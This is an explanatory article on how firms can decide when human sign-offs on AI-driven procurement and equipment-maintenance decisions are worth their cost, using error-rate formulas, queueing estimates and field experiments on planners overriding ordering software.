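# Human oversight of AI systems that make procurement and equipment maintenance decisions

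## What these systems decide and what a human approval can add

Procurement is buying what an organisation needs, from goods to resell to spare parts for its machines. Maintenance keeps its equipment fit to run. Both involve many similar decisions, such as how much to order, from whom and at what price, or which machine to inspect and when to stop it. For decades, software has advised the people who make these decisions, and in some firms it now makes the decisions and acts on them. Human oversight means that people approve, change, check or stop what the software decides. Its best-known form is the sign-off, in which a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. How much a sign-off adds depends on the decision, the kind of software and what the approver knows.

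### From forecast to payment

To restock yoghurt, a supermarket chain first needs an estimate of next week's sales in each shop, which forecasting software can produce without human help. Automated replenishment software then decides when to reorder and how much. It often works from a target level. If the target is 500 pots and the chain has 320 on its shelves or on the way, the software orders 180.

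Some large retailers have handed this step over to software. Human buyers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, traditionally received recommendations that they were free to ignore. *AI vs. human buyers*, a 2023 study of the company, describes Alibaba's early work on a system whose recommendations were final. Xie, Hao and colleagues, several of whom work for Alibaba, report in *DeepStock* (2026) that by October 2025 a single learned policy set the reorders for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, covering over a million pairings of product and warehouse. Their account of the rollout does not mention whether planners can still change or reject an order. The retailer JD.com has used a model on a smaller scale. In the field experiment behind *ORPR* (2025), the model generated live replenishment orders throughout September 2025, and by October it managed 331 products.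 The comparison group stayed on JD.com's existing algorithm, so the experiment compared two pieces of software and included no human planners.

Software can also rank the dairies that might fill the order. *Artificial Intelligence and Operations*, a review of the field by Dai and Swaminathan (2026), describes systems that compare suppliers on price, quality, reliability and financial risk and predict which will deliver late. Dai and Swaminathan still want people to oversee strategic purchases. Some firms then negotiate with suppliers through a language-model agent, a system built on a large language model that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, ordering or payment. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate low-value contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*).

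The purchase order commits the buyer to buy stated goods at a stated price. *Flowr* (2026) presents an agent for supermarket chains that picks the supplier and writes the purchase order from stock levels and forecasts. Payment is the last step. In its sales brochure *meet procurement agent* (2026), Workday promises that its software will catch overcharges before the buyer pays. AI agents can also make the payment without a person. In *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue*, Nanda cites a protocol that Coinbase launched in May 2025, which lets AI agents pay in stablecoin, a digital currency pegged to ordinary money. Nanda adds that the SAP and Oracle systems large firms use for purchasing do not yet support such protocols.

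Software can therefore take every step from forecast to payment, at least technically. The evidence gets weaker toward the later steps, from a company-wide deployment for reorders to a brochure and a blog post for payment.

### From sensor reading to return to service

A repair starts with condition monitoring, which means judging a machine's state from sensor readings while it is in use. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. An engineer writes a rule that raises an alert when, for example, the temperature passes 80°F, and the operator who receives the alert must work out what to inspect. The software issues the alert without human involvement, but diagnosis mostly remains a recommendation. *DiagnosticIQ* tested 29 language models on this step by asking what a technician should do after a rule has fired on a known machine.

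A maintenance decision goes into a work order, the instruction to inspect, repair or replace a piece of equipment. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) proposes agents that draw on manufacturers' alerts, statistical anomalies, engineers' requests and past repair records. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) lists four uses that give agents different degrees of autonomy: finding old records, diagnosing a fault on request, raising alarms for an analyst to confirm, and writing maintenance reports automatically. It proposes automatic reports only for familiar, repetitive faults, such as broken cables and sensors, and only after analysts have verified the reports in field tests.

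If the job needs a new bearing, the work order also starts a purchase. Someone must then choose when to stop the machine. Scheduling software can propose a quiet shift, but a wrong choice may idle a whole production line. After the repair, somebody checks the work and lets the machine run again. The agents described here work on the earlier steps, and mostly in tests. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for instance, sets agents more than 140 questions about monitoring and scheduling in a simulated plant. A maintenance manager can learn from such results what an agent can work out, but very little about what happens once it is allowed to act in a real plant.

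### Rules, predictors and agents

Procurement and maintenance systems use three kinds of software. Rules and optimisers follow instructions that people wrote. A rule triggers an action when a fixed condition is met, and an optimiser calculates the choice that scores best on a stated goal. Both go wrong in situations their authors did not foresee. Statistical predictors learn from past examples to estimate next week's sales or the chance that a pump will fail. They go wrong when current conditions no longer resemble those examples, a problem known as drift. Language-model agents go wrong by making unfounded claims and simple bookkeeping errors.

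*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) traces AI agents' errors on maintenance data to counting records and joining tables, which an ordinary database query does exactly. In purchasing, Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, mid-tier models in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the cost checks and human sign-offs that surround a commercial product, and they gave the models the profit formulas, so the percentages describe models working without safeguards in a simplified negotiation.

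Real products combine these kinds of software. Alibaba's system puts a neural network inside the old target-level formula, which discourages large orders when stock is already plentiful. Xie and colleagues trained it as if deliveries always took a known number of days, a weakness it shares with the formula. They concede that it may leave too little stock where delivery times vary a lot, but they take its results in use as a sign that the simplification did little harm. The kind of software suggests what a reviewer should check. For a rule, it is whether the rule was meant for the case; for a predictor, whether something has changed lately; and for an agent, whether the figures match the records.

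### From approving everything to approving nothing

A firm can require a person to approve every decision before the system acts. It can also set a veto period, in which the system announces a decision, waits, and acts unless someone objects. Silence then counts as consent, so nobody can later tell whether a manager agreed or never read the notice. Under review by exception, the system acts alone except in cases that a rule or model sends to a person. An after-the-fact audit checks a sample of decisions once they have taken effect. Finally, a firm can let the system act without any oversight.

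Researchers have published scales of autonomy since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) identifies as the first. Labels do not match from one scale to the next, which makes products harder to compare. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, so the approver reviews exceptions rather than every action. An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off.

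Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A firm can require a very capable agent to ask for approval before each step, or let a less capable one run alone on a narrow task. It can therefore choose the form of oversight for each decision rather than use one setting for a whole product.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, regardless of who authorises it. A buyer can often cancel a purchase order before the goods ship, but money already sent is harder to get back, even if a manager approved the payment. Some schemes accept reversibility in place of approval. At the middle level of *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent's action needs a person's approval, a way to return to the previous step, or some measure to limit the damage. At the next level up, people handle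 only exceptions.

*Flowr* gives a detailed example of review by exception. Its ordering agent must refer a product to a person if confidence in the forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80, or if demand has jumped more than 40% above the four-week average. In the evaluation, it referred two products because their forecasts were uncertain. The thresholds are written into the language model's instructions, so the model has to apply them itself. Ordinary code could make the same three comparisons without arithmetic errors.

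For a 2026 study, the consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology buyers. A clear majority said they keep a human in control of their AI agents, and 71% named trust in autonomous decisions as an organisational barrier. BCG sells advice on adopting such systems, and the survey did not test whether the buyers' reviews caught any mistakes.

### Three things an approval can do

A manager who must approve a purchase order may catch an error, such as a quantity with an extra zero or a price at which the deal loses money. Catching such errors takes no knowledge beyond what is already in the system's data, so software can often do it too. Liang and Xu conclude that weaker negotiating models need an automatic profit check, which takes only a few lines of code.

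An approval can also add private information, which is relevant information that the reviewer has and the data lack. For example, if the marketing team cancelled a yoghurt promotion this morning, a confident forecast will still pass all three of *Flowr*'s thresholds, and only someone who knows about the cancellation can stop the order. But Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers*, an article on research at Alibaba, reports that the software can outperform human buyers in times of deep disruption, partly because people tend to overreact to risk.

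Finally, an approval can show that someone with the authority to commit the firm's money consented. Nanda describes a payment standard from Google in which a cryptographically signed mandate proves that a person authorised a specific purchase, but the signature does not prove that the person looked at the price.

An approval can give consent, catch errors or add private information, and it may do any of these without the others. A finance director who approves 300 orders in a morning has consented to all of them but probably checked none. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking, makes this more likely. Dai and Swaminathan cite experiments in which people followed a system's advice even when it contradicted their own assessment. A technician who mentions that a pump will be scrapped next month adds private information, but may have no authority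 to approve anything. A firm that adds a sign-off should therefore know which of the three it wants. If it only needs consent, a spending limit agreed in advance may be enough. If it wants errors caught, the approval has to improve enough decisions to justify the delay.

### Warnings that are mostly wrong

In equipment maintenance, the number of errors to catch depends heavily on how rare failures are. Suppose a plant has 1,000 machines, and 20 of them will fail next month if nobody intervenes, a base rate of 2%. Suppose also that the monitoring system flags 80% of those 20 machines and 5% of the others.

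| | Would fail | Would not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No warning | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 49 are false alarms, warnings about equipment that would not have failed in the period. The 4 are misses, failures that came without a warning. Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by the predicted failure when nobody intervenes. Here it is 16 out of 65, or about 25%. A vendor who quotes a 5% false alarm rate and a technician who complains that three in four warnings are wrong can both be right, because the vendor divides the false alarms by the number of healthy machines and the technician divides them by the number of warnings.

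This is mostly due to the low base rate of failures. If 100 of the machines were going to fail, the same system would give 80 correct warnings and 45 false alarms, and its precision would rise to 64%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the system in the table classifies 94.7% of the machines correctly, while one that never gave a warning would classify 98% correctly. Dai and Swaminathan therefore recommend tracking false positives and false negatives (here, false alarms and missed failures) alongside accuracy.

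Precision is also hard to measure in a working plant. Once a technician has replaced the bearing, nobody can observe whether the old one would have failed, although taking it apart may give a good indication. Similarly, the JD.com researchers omitted the stockout rate from their results because they could not infer what would have happened under different orders.

A person who must approve each work order sees the 65 warnings. Approving all of them sends technicians to 49 machines that did not need a visit, and rejecting all of them lets 16 failures through, so a reviewer who can tell the two groups apart is useful. That reviewer does not see the 4 failures that the system missed. To find them, someone has to check machines with no warning. Similarly, a manager who approves purchase orders does not see the yoghurt that the software failed to order.

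## Working out whether a review is worth its cost and delay

A review is worth doing when the losses it prevents exceed the costs it adds. Those costs are the reviewer's time, the delay, and any good decisions the reviewer changes for the worse. A manager can make this comparison by hand with a short formula, but accurate values are harder to find, especially for the share of the system's decisions that are wrong.

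### What counts as an error

A firm can easily count how many decisions its reviewers changed, but that number is not the system's error rate. If a planner changes 30 orders out of 100, the firm knows only that the planner and the system disagreed 30 times, and the planner may have been the one who was wrong. If the planner changes none, the orders may be excellent, or the planner may have stopped reading them.

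Past human decisions make a poor answer key for the same reason. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases, from order to payment. They built a simple simulated agent from the earlier 80% of the cases and let it choose the next step in the rest. At one setting, its choice matched the recorded step in 63.7% of the decisions it took alone. A mismatch means that the agent departed from the recorded step, which may itself have been a mistake. Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that they tested imitation and that this is no substitute for evaluating a deployed system.

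It is better to judge a decision by its results. A decision is wrong if another choice would have led to a better result on average, given everything that people at the firm knew at the time. An order for a cancelled promotion is therefore an error if someone at the firm knew about the cancellation, even if the software had no access to that information. The definition uses the average because luck affects single results. A shop that orders 180 pots of yoghurt and sells 120 because of a storm may still have placed the best possible order that morning. Over several hundred orders, most of the luck evens out.

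### Outcomes that nobody sees

A firm sees only the result of the choice it made, not the result of the alternative. Sometimes the choice also determines whether there is any result to see, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court that detains a defendant before trial cannot learn whether that person would have come back. Similarly, a plant that replaces a bearing cannot learn whether the old one would have failed.

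This can badly bias an error rate. In the earlier example, 16 of the 65 warnings were correct, so the true precision was 25%. Suppose technicians repair the 40 machines that look worst, and 2 of the other 25 fail. Precision calculated from only the unrepaired machines is 8%, because the technicians had already repaired most of the machines that were going to fail.

A shop's sales records understate demand when it runs out of stock. If a shop stocks 180 pots and sells the last one on Thursday, the till records 180 sales but not the customers who come for one on Friday. Software that learns from those records will order too little again. A reviewer who checks the order against the sales will miss the error because the two match.

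Public test data can avoid the problem of hidden failures. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses a NASA collection of sensor records from jet engines that ran until they failed. Because the data contain no maintenance, they show every failure but cannot show what an overhaul achieves, so the study had to assume its effect. A good score on such data is therefore evidence that a system can predict failures, but it does not show how much money a buyer would save by acting on the predictions.

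Experts can estimate some of the outcomes that nobody observes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment determines whether anyone can observe their recovery. It scores predictions in the usual way when the outcome is certain, and otherwise against experts' estimates of what would have happened. Similarly, a technician at a plant can examine a dismantled bearing and estimate what would have happened if it had stayed in service. That estimate is more useful if the technician does not know what the software predicted.

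### Collecting the missing evidence

Shadow running, in which the system makes decisions but doesn't act on them, is the safest way to start. It produces a list of disagreements between the system and the planners, some of which can be resolved by what happens later. Suppose planners stocked 180 pots and the shop sold 150. If the system would have stocked 140, it would have left the shop 10 pots short. But if the system would have stocked 220 and all 180 sold, nobody can tell whether the extra 40 would have sold too. Shadow running is therefore better at exposing orders that are too small than orders that are too large, at least for products that often sell out.

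Where a failure would be cheap and harmless, a plant can also leave some warnings alone and see whether the machines fail. Ventilation fans with a standby unit are a reasonable choice. The plant should pick the fans at random, because technicians left to choose will pick the ones they think are healthy. If 5 of 20 such fans fail, the measured precision is 25%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 49%. This estimate applies only to the fans. The plant should also pick at random which machines without a warning to check for missed faults.

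To test overrides, a firm can let planners enter their changes as usual but carry them out only at randomly chosen sites, leaving the system's order in place elsewhere. The firm then compares profits on the orders that planners wanted to change, with and without the change. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* reports that merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77%. This kind of test is less reliable if sites share a warehouse, since they can affect each other's stock, or if planners notice that their changes are often not carried out and take less care over them.

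### The value of one review

In the formula, p is the probability that a decision is wrong, d is the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and L is the loss that a correction avoids. Corrections are therefore worth an average of p·d·L per decision.

The decision is right with probability 1 − p. The reviewer then wrongly changes it with probability f, which costs H. These mistakes cost (1 − p)·f·H on average. Every review also takes c of the reviewer's time and costs D in waiting, whatever the reviewer concludes. The value of the review is what remains:

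**V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·H − c − D**

If V is positive, the review is worth having. Setting V to zero gives the error rate at which the review breaks even:

**break-even p = (f·H + c + D) / (d·L + f·H)**

A firm that has tested overrides at random sites doesn't have to estimate each input separately. It can use the average gain from carrying out the overrides, taken over all the orders that planners reviewed, as an estimate of p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·H, and then subtract the cost of time and waiting.

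The three cases below use invented figures, with amounts in dollars.

| | Routine order line | Large equipment purchase | Urgent shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, share of decisions that are wrong | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| d, share of wrong decisions corrected | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| L, loss avoided by a correction | 400 | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| f, share of right decisions wrongly changed | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| H, loss from a wrong change | 50 | 5,000 | 60,000 |
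| c, reviewer's time | 3 | 40 | 20 |
| D, cost of waiting | 1 | 200 | 300 |
| **V, value of the review** | **−0.67** | **+1,118** | **−2,620** |

An order line is one product on an order. Out of 1,000 routine lines, 20 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 12 of them, which saves $4,800, but also introduces errors into about 29 of the 980 good lines, at a cost of $1,470. Review time and waiting cost another $4,000, so reviewing all 1,000 lines loses $670.

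Small changes in the inputs would reverse this result. The review breaks even at an error rate of 2.3%. It would also pay if the reviewer caught 69% of the errors instead of 60%, or if the average error cost $460. A firm would have to audit about 10,000 lines to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 2.3% with reasonable confidence, so it would do better to find out which lines are most likely to be wrong.

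The equipment purchase leaves much more room for error in the estimates. The review would still pay for itself if only 1.3% of the purchases were wrong, or if the reviewer caught only 16% of the bad ones. Delay is more likely to make the review not worth doing, because the review stops paying for itself once the wait costs about $1,320. Waiting could cost that much if the machine should already be earning money.

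In the shutdown case, a person must approve the system's decision to stop a machine. A needless stop costs $8,000 in lost production, while cancelling a necessary one causes $60,000 of damage. The waiting cost of $300 reflects a 0.5% chance that the machine suffers that damage before anyone answers. Even if the reviewer recognised every needless stop, V would be −2,220, so better detection alone cannot make this review worthwhile. For the review to be worthwhile, the reviewer would have to cancel fewer than about one in 675 of the necessary stops, or the system would have to be wrong about 47% of the time.

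Some warning systems are that bad, including the one in the earlier example, where about 75% of the warnings were false alarms. If such a system stopped machines by itself, and the other figures stayed the same, a review would be worth about $1,930 per stop. A sign-off that is harmful with a good system can therefore be valuable with a poor one. A decision to keep a machine running needs its own calculation because the two losses are reversed, so the reviewer may prevent $60,000 of damage or cause an $8,000 stop.

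### Reviewing some decisions and leaving the rest

If nobody can tell one decision from another, the formula gives the same answer for all of them, and the firm should review all of them or none. Manufacturers know this from inspecting the parts they buy. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule, that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to inspect every part or none. One condition is that a defective part always makes the final product fail its test.

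If a reviewer catches every error and introduces none, the formula simplifies to V = p·L − c − D. The reviewer's time and the delay together cost $4 per order line and an error costs $400, so reviewing every line is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 1%. For the imperfect reviewer in the table, the threshold is 2.3%. The actual error rate is 2%, so a firm that ignores its reviewers' mistakes will review every line, even though this costs more than it saves.

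A filter can make review worthwhile by picking out the decisions most likely to be wrong. It can be a model that selects orders for review, or a plain rule, such as a limit on how far an order may depart from last month's. Suppose a filter picks out 100 of 1,000 order lines, and 10 of those 100 are wrong. Correcting 6 of the errors saves $2,400, spoiling about 3 good lines costs $135, and time and waiting cost $400. The firm gains $1,865, or $18.65 per line reviewed, before paying for the filter, whereas it would lose $670 by reviewing all 1,000 lines. It accepts that the other 10 errors will go through, since finding them among the remaining 900 lines would cost more than the errors do.

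A buyer cannot tell from a system's overall accuracy how well such a filter will work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. A plausible explanation is that the second system's doubtful cases were easier to pick out. A buyer should ask a vendor how many cases people will have to review, as well as how often the system is right.

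Some economists also favour leaving part of a task to people, but for a different reason. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that partial automation is often cheaper than full automation because the last few points of accuracy cost a disproportionate amount. Its calculations concern computer vision and compare the wages a firm saves with the cost of building and running the system. Under partial automation in its model, people do the work the software cannot do well enough, and the quality of the finished work stays at a required level. The model therefore leaves out losses from errors and delays, and a firm cannot use it to decide whether to add a human sign-off to decisions that software already makes.

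### Measuring the reviewer

To estimate d, a firm can plant known errors among the real decisions and count how many the reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such tests, using synthetic failures, outputs known to be bad, or replays of near misses. The firm has to remove the errors it planted before any of them take effect. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, because a reviewer who catches every extra zero may still miss a wrong delivery time.

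To measure f, the firm also needs to give reviewers decisions it knows to be right, since planted errors do not measure it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as reviewers using both correct decisions and planted errors. The models judged whether recommended restaurants met a customer's requirements, and they could see the evidence of every planted error. They caught nearly all the errors, but one model wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. This rose to 96% as the accompanying explanation of how the recommendation was made grew more detailed. The rate barely changed for two frontier models.

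These results do not apply to human buyers, but they show why an evaluation of a review should count the good decisions it wrongly changes as well as the errors it catches. If a reviewer of the equipment purchases caught every error but wrongly changed 58% of the good decisions, V would fall from +1,118 to −495.

In Pal and Bhattacharya's study, a simulated agent had to hand a step to a person when its uncertainty reached a set level. As they lowered that level, the average number of human interventions rose from 1.90 to 3.02 per purchase, and the share of purchases completed without a wrong step by the agent rose from 45.2% to 55.6%. This calculation treats every step handed to a person as correct, which amounts to setting d at 100% and f at zero. The gain would probably be smaller with real reviewers.

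The inputs also depend on each other. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds fewer errors than the last. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors, a ten-minute check 86%, and a fifteen-minute check 95%. So a firm that cuts c will usually cut d as well. The best length of a check depends on how common errors are. In Lijo's example, a missed error wastes ten hours and a repair takes ten minutes, so checking is no longer worth the time once the error rate falls below 0.85%.

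A firm has to check many cases to show that the error rate is that low. If it finds no errors, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked, at 95% confidence. Lijo calculates that a firm needs to check 352 cases without finding an error to support a limit of 0.85%.

Reviewers act on their estimate of the error rate p, which may be wrong. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but the missed errors turn this saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also ran a small experiment with an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked far fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of the briefs, compared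 with none when it was given the true rate.

### When reviewers are busy

D depends on how busy the reviewers are. Decisions arrive irregularly, so even a team that can handle the average load sometimes falls behind. With little spare time, it takes long to catch up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory to describe this. If ρ is the share of the team's time already in use, the average wait is

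**wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × variability × average review time**

The variability factor equals 1 when the standard deviation of review times equals their average. It is smaller when review times are more uniform and larger when a few reviews take very long. The waits below assume a factor of 1 and an average review time of ten minutes.

| Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before the review starts |
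|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 30 minutes |

Suppose the $1 waiting cost for an order line reflects a ten-minute wait and grows in proportion to the wait. At 95% occupancy, D is then $19, and the value of reviewing a line the filter picked out falls from $18.65 to $0.65. At 96%, that value is negative. A manager who keeps reviewers fully occupied to save on wages may therefore cancel out the value of their work.

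Each new review also delays the cases behind it. At 90% occupancy, the same formula implies that one extra ten-minute review waits 90 minutes and adds about 900 minutes to the combined wait of other cases. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) builds this delay into a rule for content moderation, where software decides which posts a person should see. The rule weighs the risk of leaving a post to the software against the congestion its review would cause. A purchasing department could likewise send fewer doubtful orders to its reviewers in the week before Christmas.

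Missed errors lengthen the queue when the same team has to fix them. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's invented examples, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI, including corrections. Waits are still longer with AI unless doing all the work by hand would keep the team busy more than about three-quarters of the time, because an occasional long correction delays every task behind it.

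Their model also predicts that busy reviewers will sensibly check less. In one calculation, reviewers look only at cases with at least a 10.6% risk of error. When risky cases become more common, that threshold rises to 32.9%, because every minute spent on one case delays more of the others. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that D can rise and d can fall in the same busy week. A firm that measured d in a quiet month should therefore measure it again in a busy one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds that limit, the firm should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

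A purchase may also have to wait more than once. In Pal and Bhattacharya's data, one setting allowed 72.2% of steps to go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of purchases went through without any stop. The cost of waiting therefore depends on all the reviews a purchase goes through, and a department that counts only the delay from its own review will underestimate it.

### Losses that do not fit the formula

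The formula uses averages, so it is unreliable for rare catastrophes. Suppose an error would cost $10 million and occurs once in 100,000 decisions. With d at 60%, a review prevents an average loss of $60. A review that costs $40 in time and delay therefore seems worthwhile, but it isn't if the error is three times rarer. A firm is unlikely to know which rate is right, because it would need about 300,000 audits without such an error to support even the higher rate as an upper limit. Averaging also makes a tiny chance of bankruptcy look the same as a small regular expense. For such decisions, a firm should first identify the losses it could not survive, then restrict the system so that no single error can cause one.

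When an error repeats, L is far larger than the loss on a single order. One wrong delivery time in a database can spoil thousands of orders, and a reviewer who notices it in the first may save all the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how the all-or-none rule can fail when errors spread. In its example, the expected harm from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, so the rule would have people review nothing. But when unreviewed errors can feed into later actions, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

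Some things have no agreed price, such as fair treatment of a small supplier or the skill that planners lose when they stop making decisions. Leaving them out of the formula treats them as worth nothing. A manager can instead calculate how much they would have to be worth to justify the reviews. If a firm reviews 20,000 routine order lines a year at a loss of $0.67 each, the reviews cost it $13,400 a year more than they save. The manager can then judge whether keeping the planners in practice is worth that much, without putting an exact value on their skill.

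Lijo recommends the same approach for the cost of an error, which people in a firm often dispute. If skipping a check saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, skipping it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Two managers who disagree about how long an error takes to fix may still agree on whether it takes more or less than 600 minutes.

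## Stock orders: when planners improve on the system

Firms let planners change stock orders because planners may have information that the software lacks. Two field experiments in spare-parts retailing tested whether these changes increase profitability, with opposite results. Overrides cut profitability by 5.77% in the car-parts experiment, while people's changes raised it by 4.92% in the other. The two firms let people change different things, which may explain part of the difference.

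### Two experiments on spare parts

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer used a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged slow sellers for removal. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the forecasts drew on local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. The buyers rejected more than half of the tool's proposed removals. In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed these overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

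The 5.77% loss in the stores that followed the overrides is an average over all products. For growth-stage products, which had only recently come onto the market, the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall result was still a loss because the vast majority of car parts are at a mature or declining stage, where the buyers did worse than the tool.

The buyers' advantage with new products probably came from information the software didn't have. A new part has no sales history for software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, a dealership replaces its parts and buys them directly from the manufacturer, so an independent retailer sees few of the early sales. The manufacturer does see them, and the researchers learned from interviews that buyers and suppliers often discuss such information.

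Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, report on a spare-parts chain whose merchants could change the demand forecast that an algorithm used to make inventory decisions. Profitability was 4.92% higher than under automation without human intervention. The *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”* covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and compares products that the chain left to the algorithm with products whose forecasts merchants could change. The decisions again concerned which stores should carry a part, with about 5 additions and 21 removals for the average product.

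### Why the results differ

In the second experiment too, the merchants' changes helped most with new products. The average squared forecast error was about 60% lower than under automation for growth-stage products and almost the same for established ones. But only 521 products, or 3%, were in their growth stage. By a rough calculation from the appendix's figures, established products accounted for about 70% of the total gain in profit. The merchants therefore made money on established products, where the buyers in the first experiment had lost it, so product age alone cannot explain why the two experiments had opposite results.

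The merchants also changed an input, whereas the buyers vetoed an output. Suppose a merchant hears that sales of a brake sensor will soon triple. If she raises the forecast, the algorithm still compares the sensor with other parts that could use the shelf space, and it may still drop the sensor from stores where few people drive the car it fits. A buyer who vetoes the removal keeps the sensor on the shelf, even if another part would earn more there.

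*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of change directly on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, though with a language model in the planner's place. In one arrangement, the model estimated demand and delivery times, and a standard formula calculated the order. In the other, the model saw the formula's order and could change it. The score is profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

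When delivery times were known, changing the inputs worked slightly better than changing the output, scoring 0.537 against 0.525 on real sales data from the clothing retailer H&M. When delivery times varied and a quarter of the orders never arrived, changing the output scored 0.385 and changing the inputs 0.218. The formula kept counting lost orders as stock on its way, and better estimates could not correct that. So it makes sense to change an input if the system's method suits the case and one of its numbers is wrong, but the planner has to change the order if the method leaves something out.

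Store managers at a supermarket chain regularly improved on their ordering system's advice. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of product and store. The managers often ordered earlier than the system advised, which moved deliveries from busy days to quiet ones. The system ignored the work of unpacking and shelving, and the extra sales that fuller shelves can bring. The researchers then used the managers' changes to build a correction into the orders. Their method spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. When planners keep making the same override, a firm can therefore use it to identify what its system lacks and automate the correction.

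*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* proposes Human-Guided Learning, a method that repeatedly adjusts how much weight it gives to a person's forecast and to the model's. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, it was more accurate than either letting people adjust the finished forecast or adding their judgment to the model's inputs. However, accuracy is an imperfect guide to profit. In the 2025 experiment, the merchants' changes improved forecast accuracy by about the same amount for products from large and small suppliers, but raised profit more for products from large suppliers.

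The two field experiments cannot show how much of the contrast comes from changing inputs instead of outputs. The buyers in the first could only keep parts that the tool had recommended removing, so all their mistakes left too much stock on the shelves, while the merchants in the second could move a forecast either way. The algorithms and the people also differed. To isolate the effect, a retailer would have to let merchants change the forecast for some randomly chosen products and veto the decision for others. Both experiments also concern parts that stores stock in case somebody needs them, and at the first retailer, stock turned over only about once a year. Neither percentage may apply to a supermarket that reorders yoghurt every day.

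### Good and bad reasons to change an order

Even a planner with useful private information can make a forecast worse. An adjustment helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the error. If the system forecasts 110 sales and the true figure turns out to be 100, subtracting 5 or 15 leaves the forecast off by 5 instead of 10, but subtracting 25 leaves it off by 15.

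Kesavan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all forecasts together. If e is the system's error and a is the planner's change, the new error is e + a, and its variance is

**var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2·cov(e, a)**

The planner's changes add variance, var(a), so they reduce the total variance only if they tend to oppose the system's errors strongly enough that cov(e, a) is below −½·var(a). In the 2025 experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, but their tendency to oppose the errors removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768. The average change was close to zero, so the merchants had some idea which products the forecast was wrong about and weren't just correcting a forecast that was always too high or too low.

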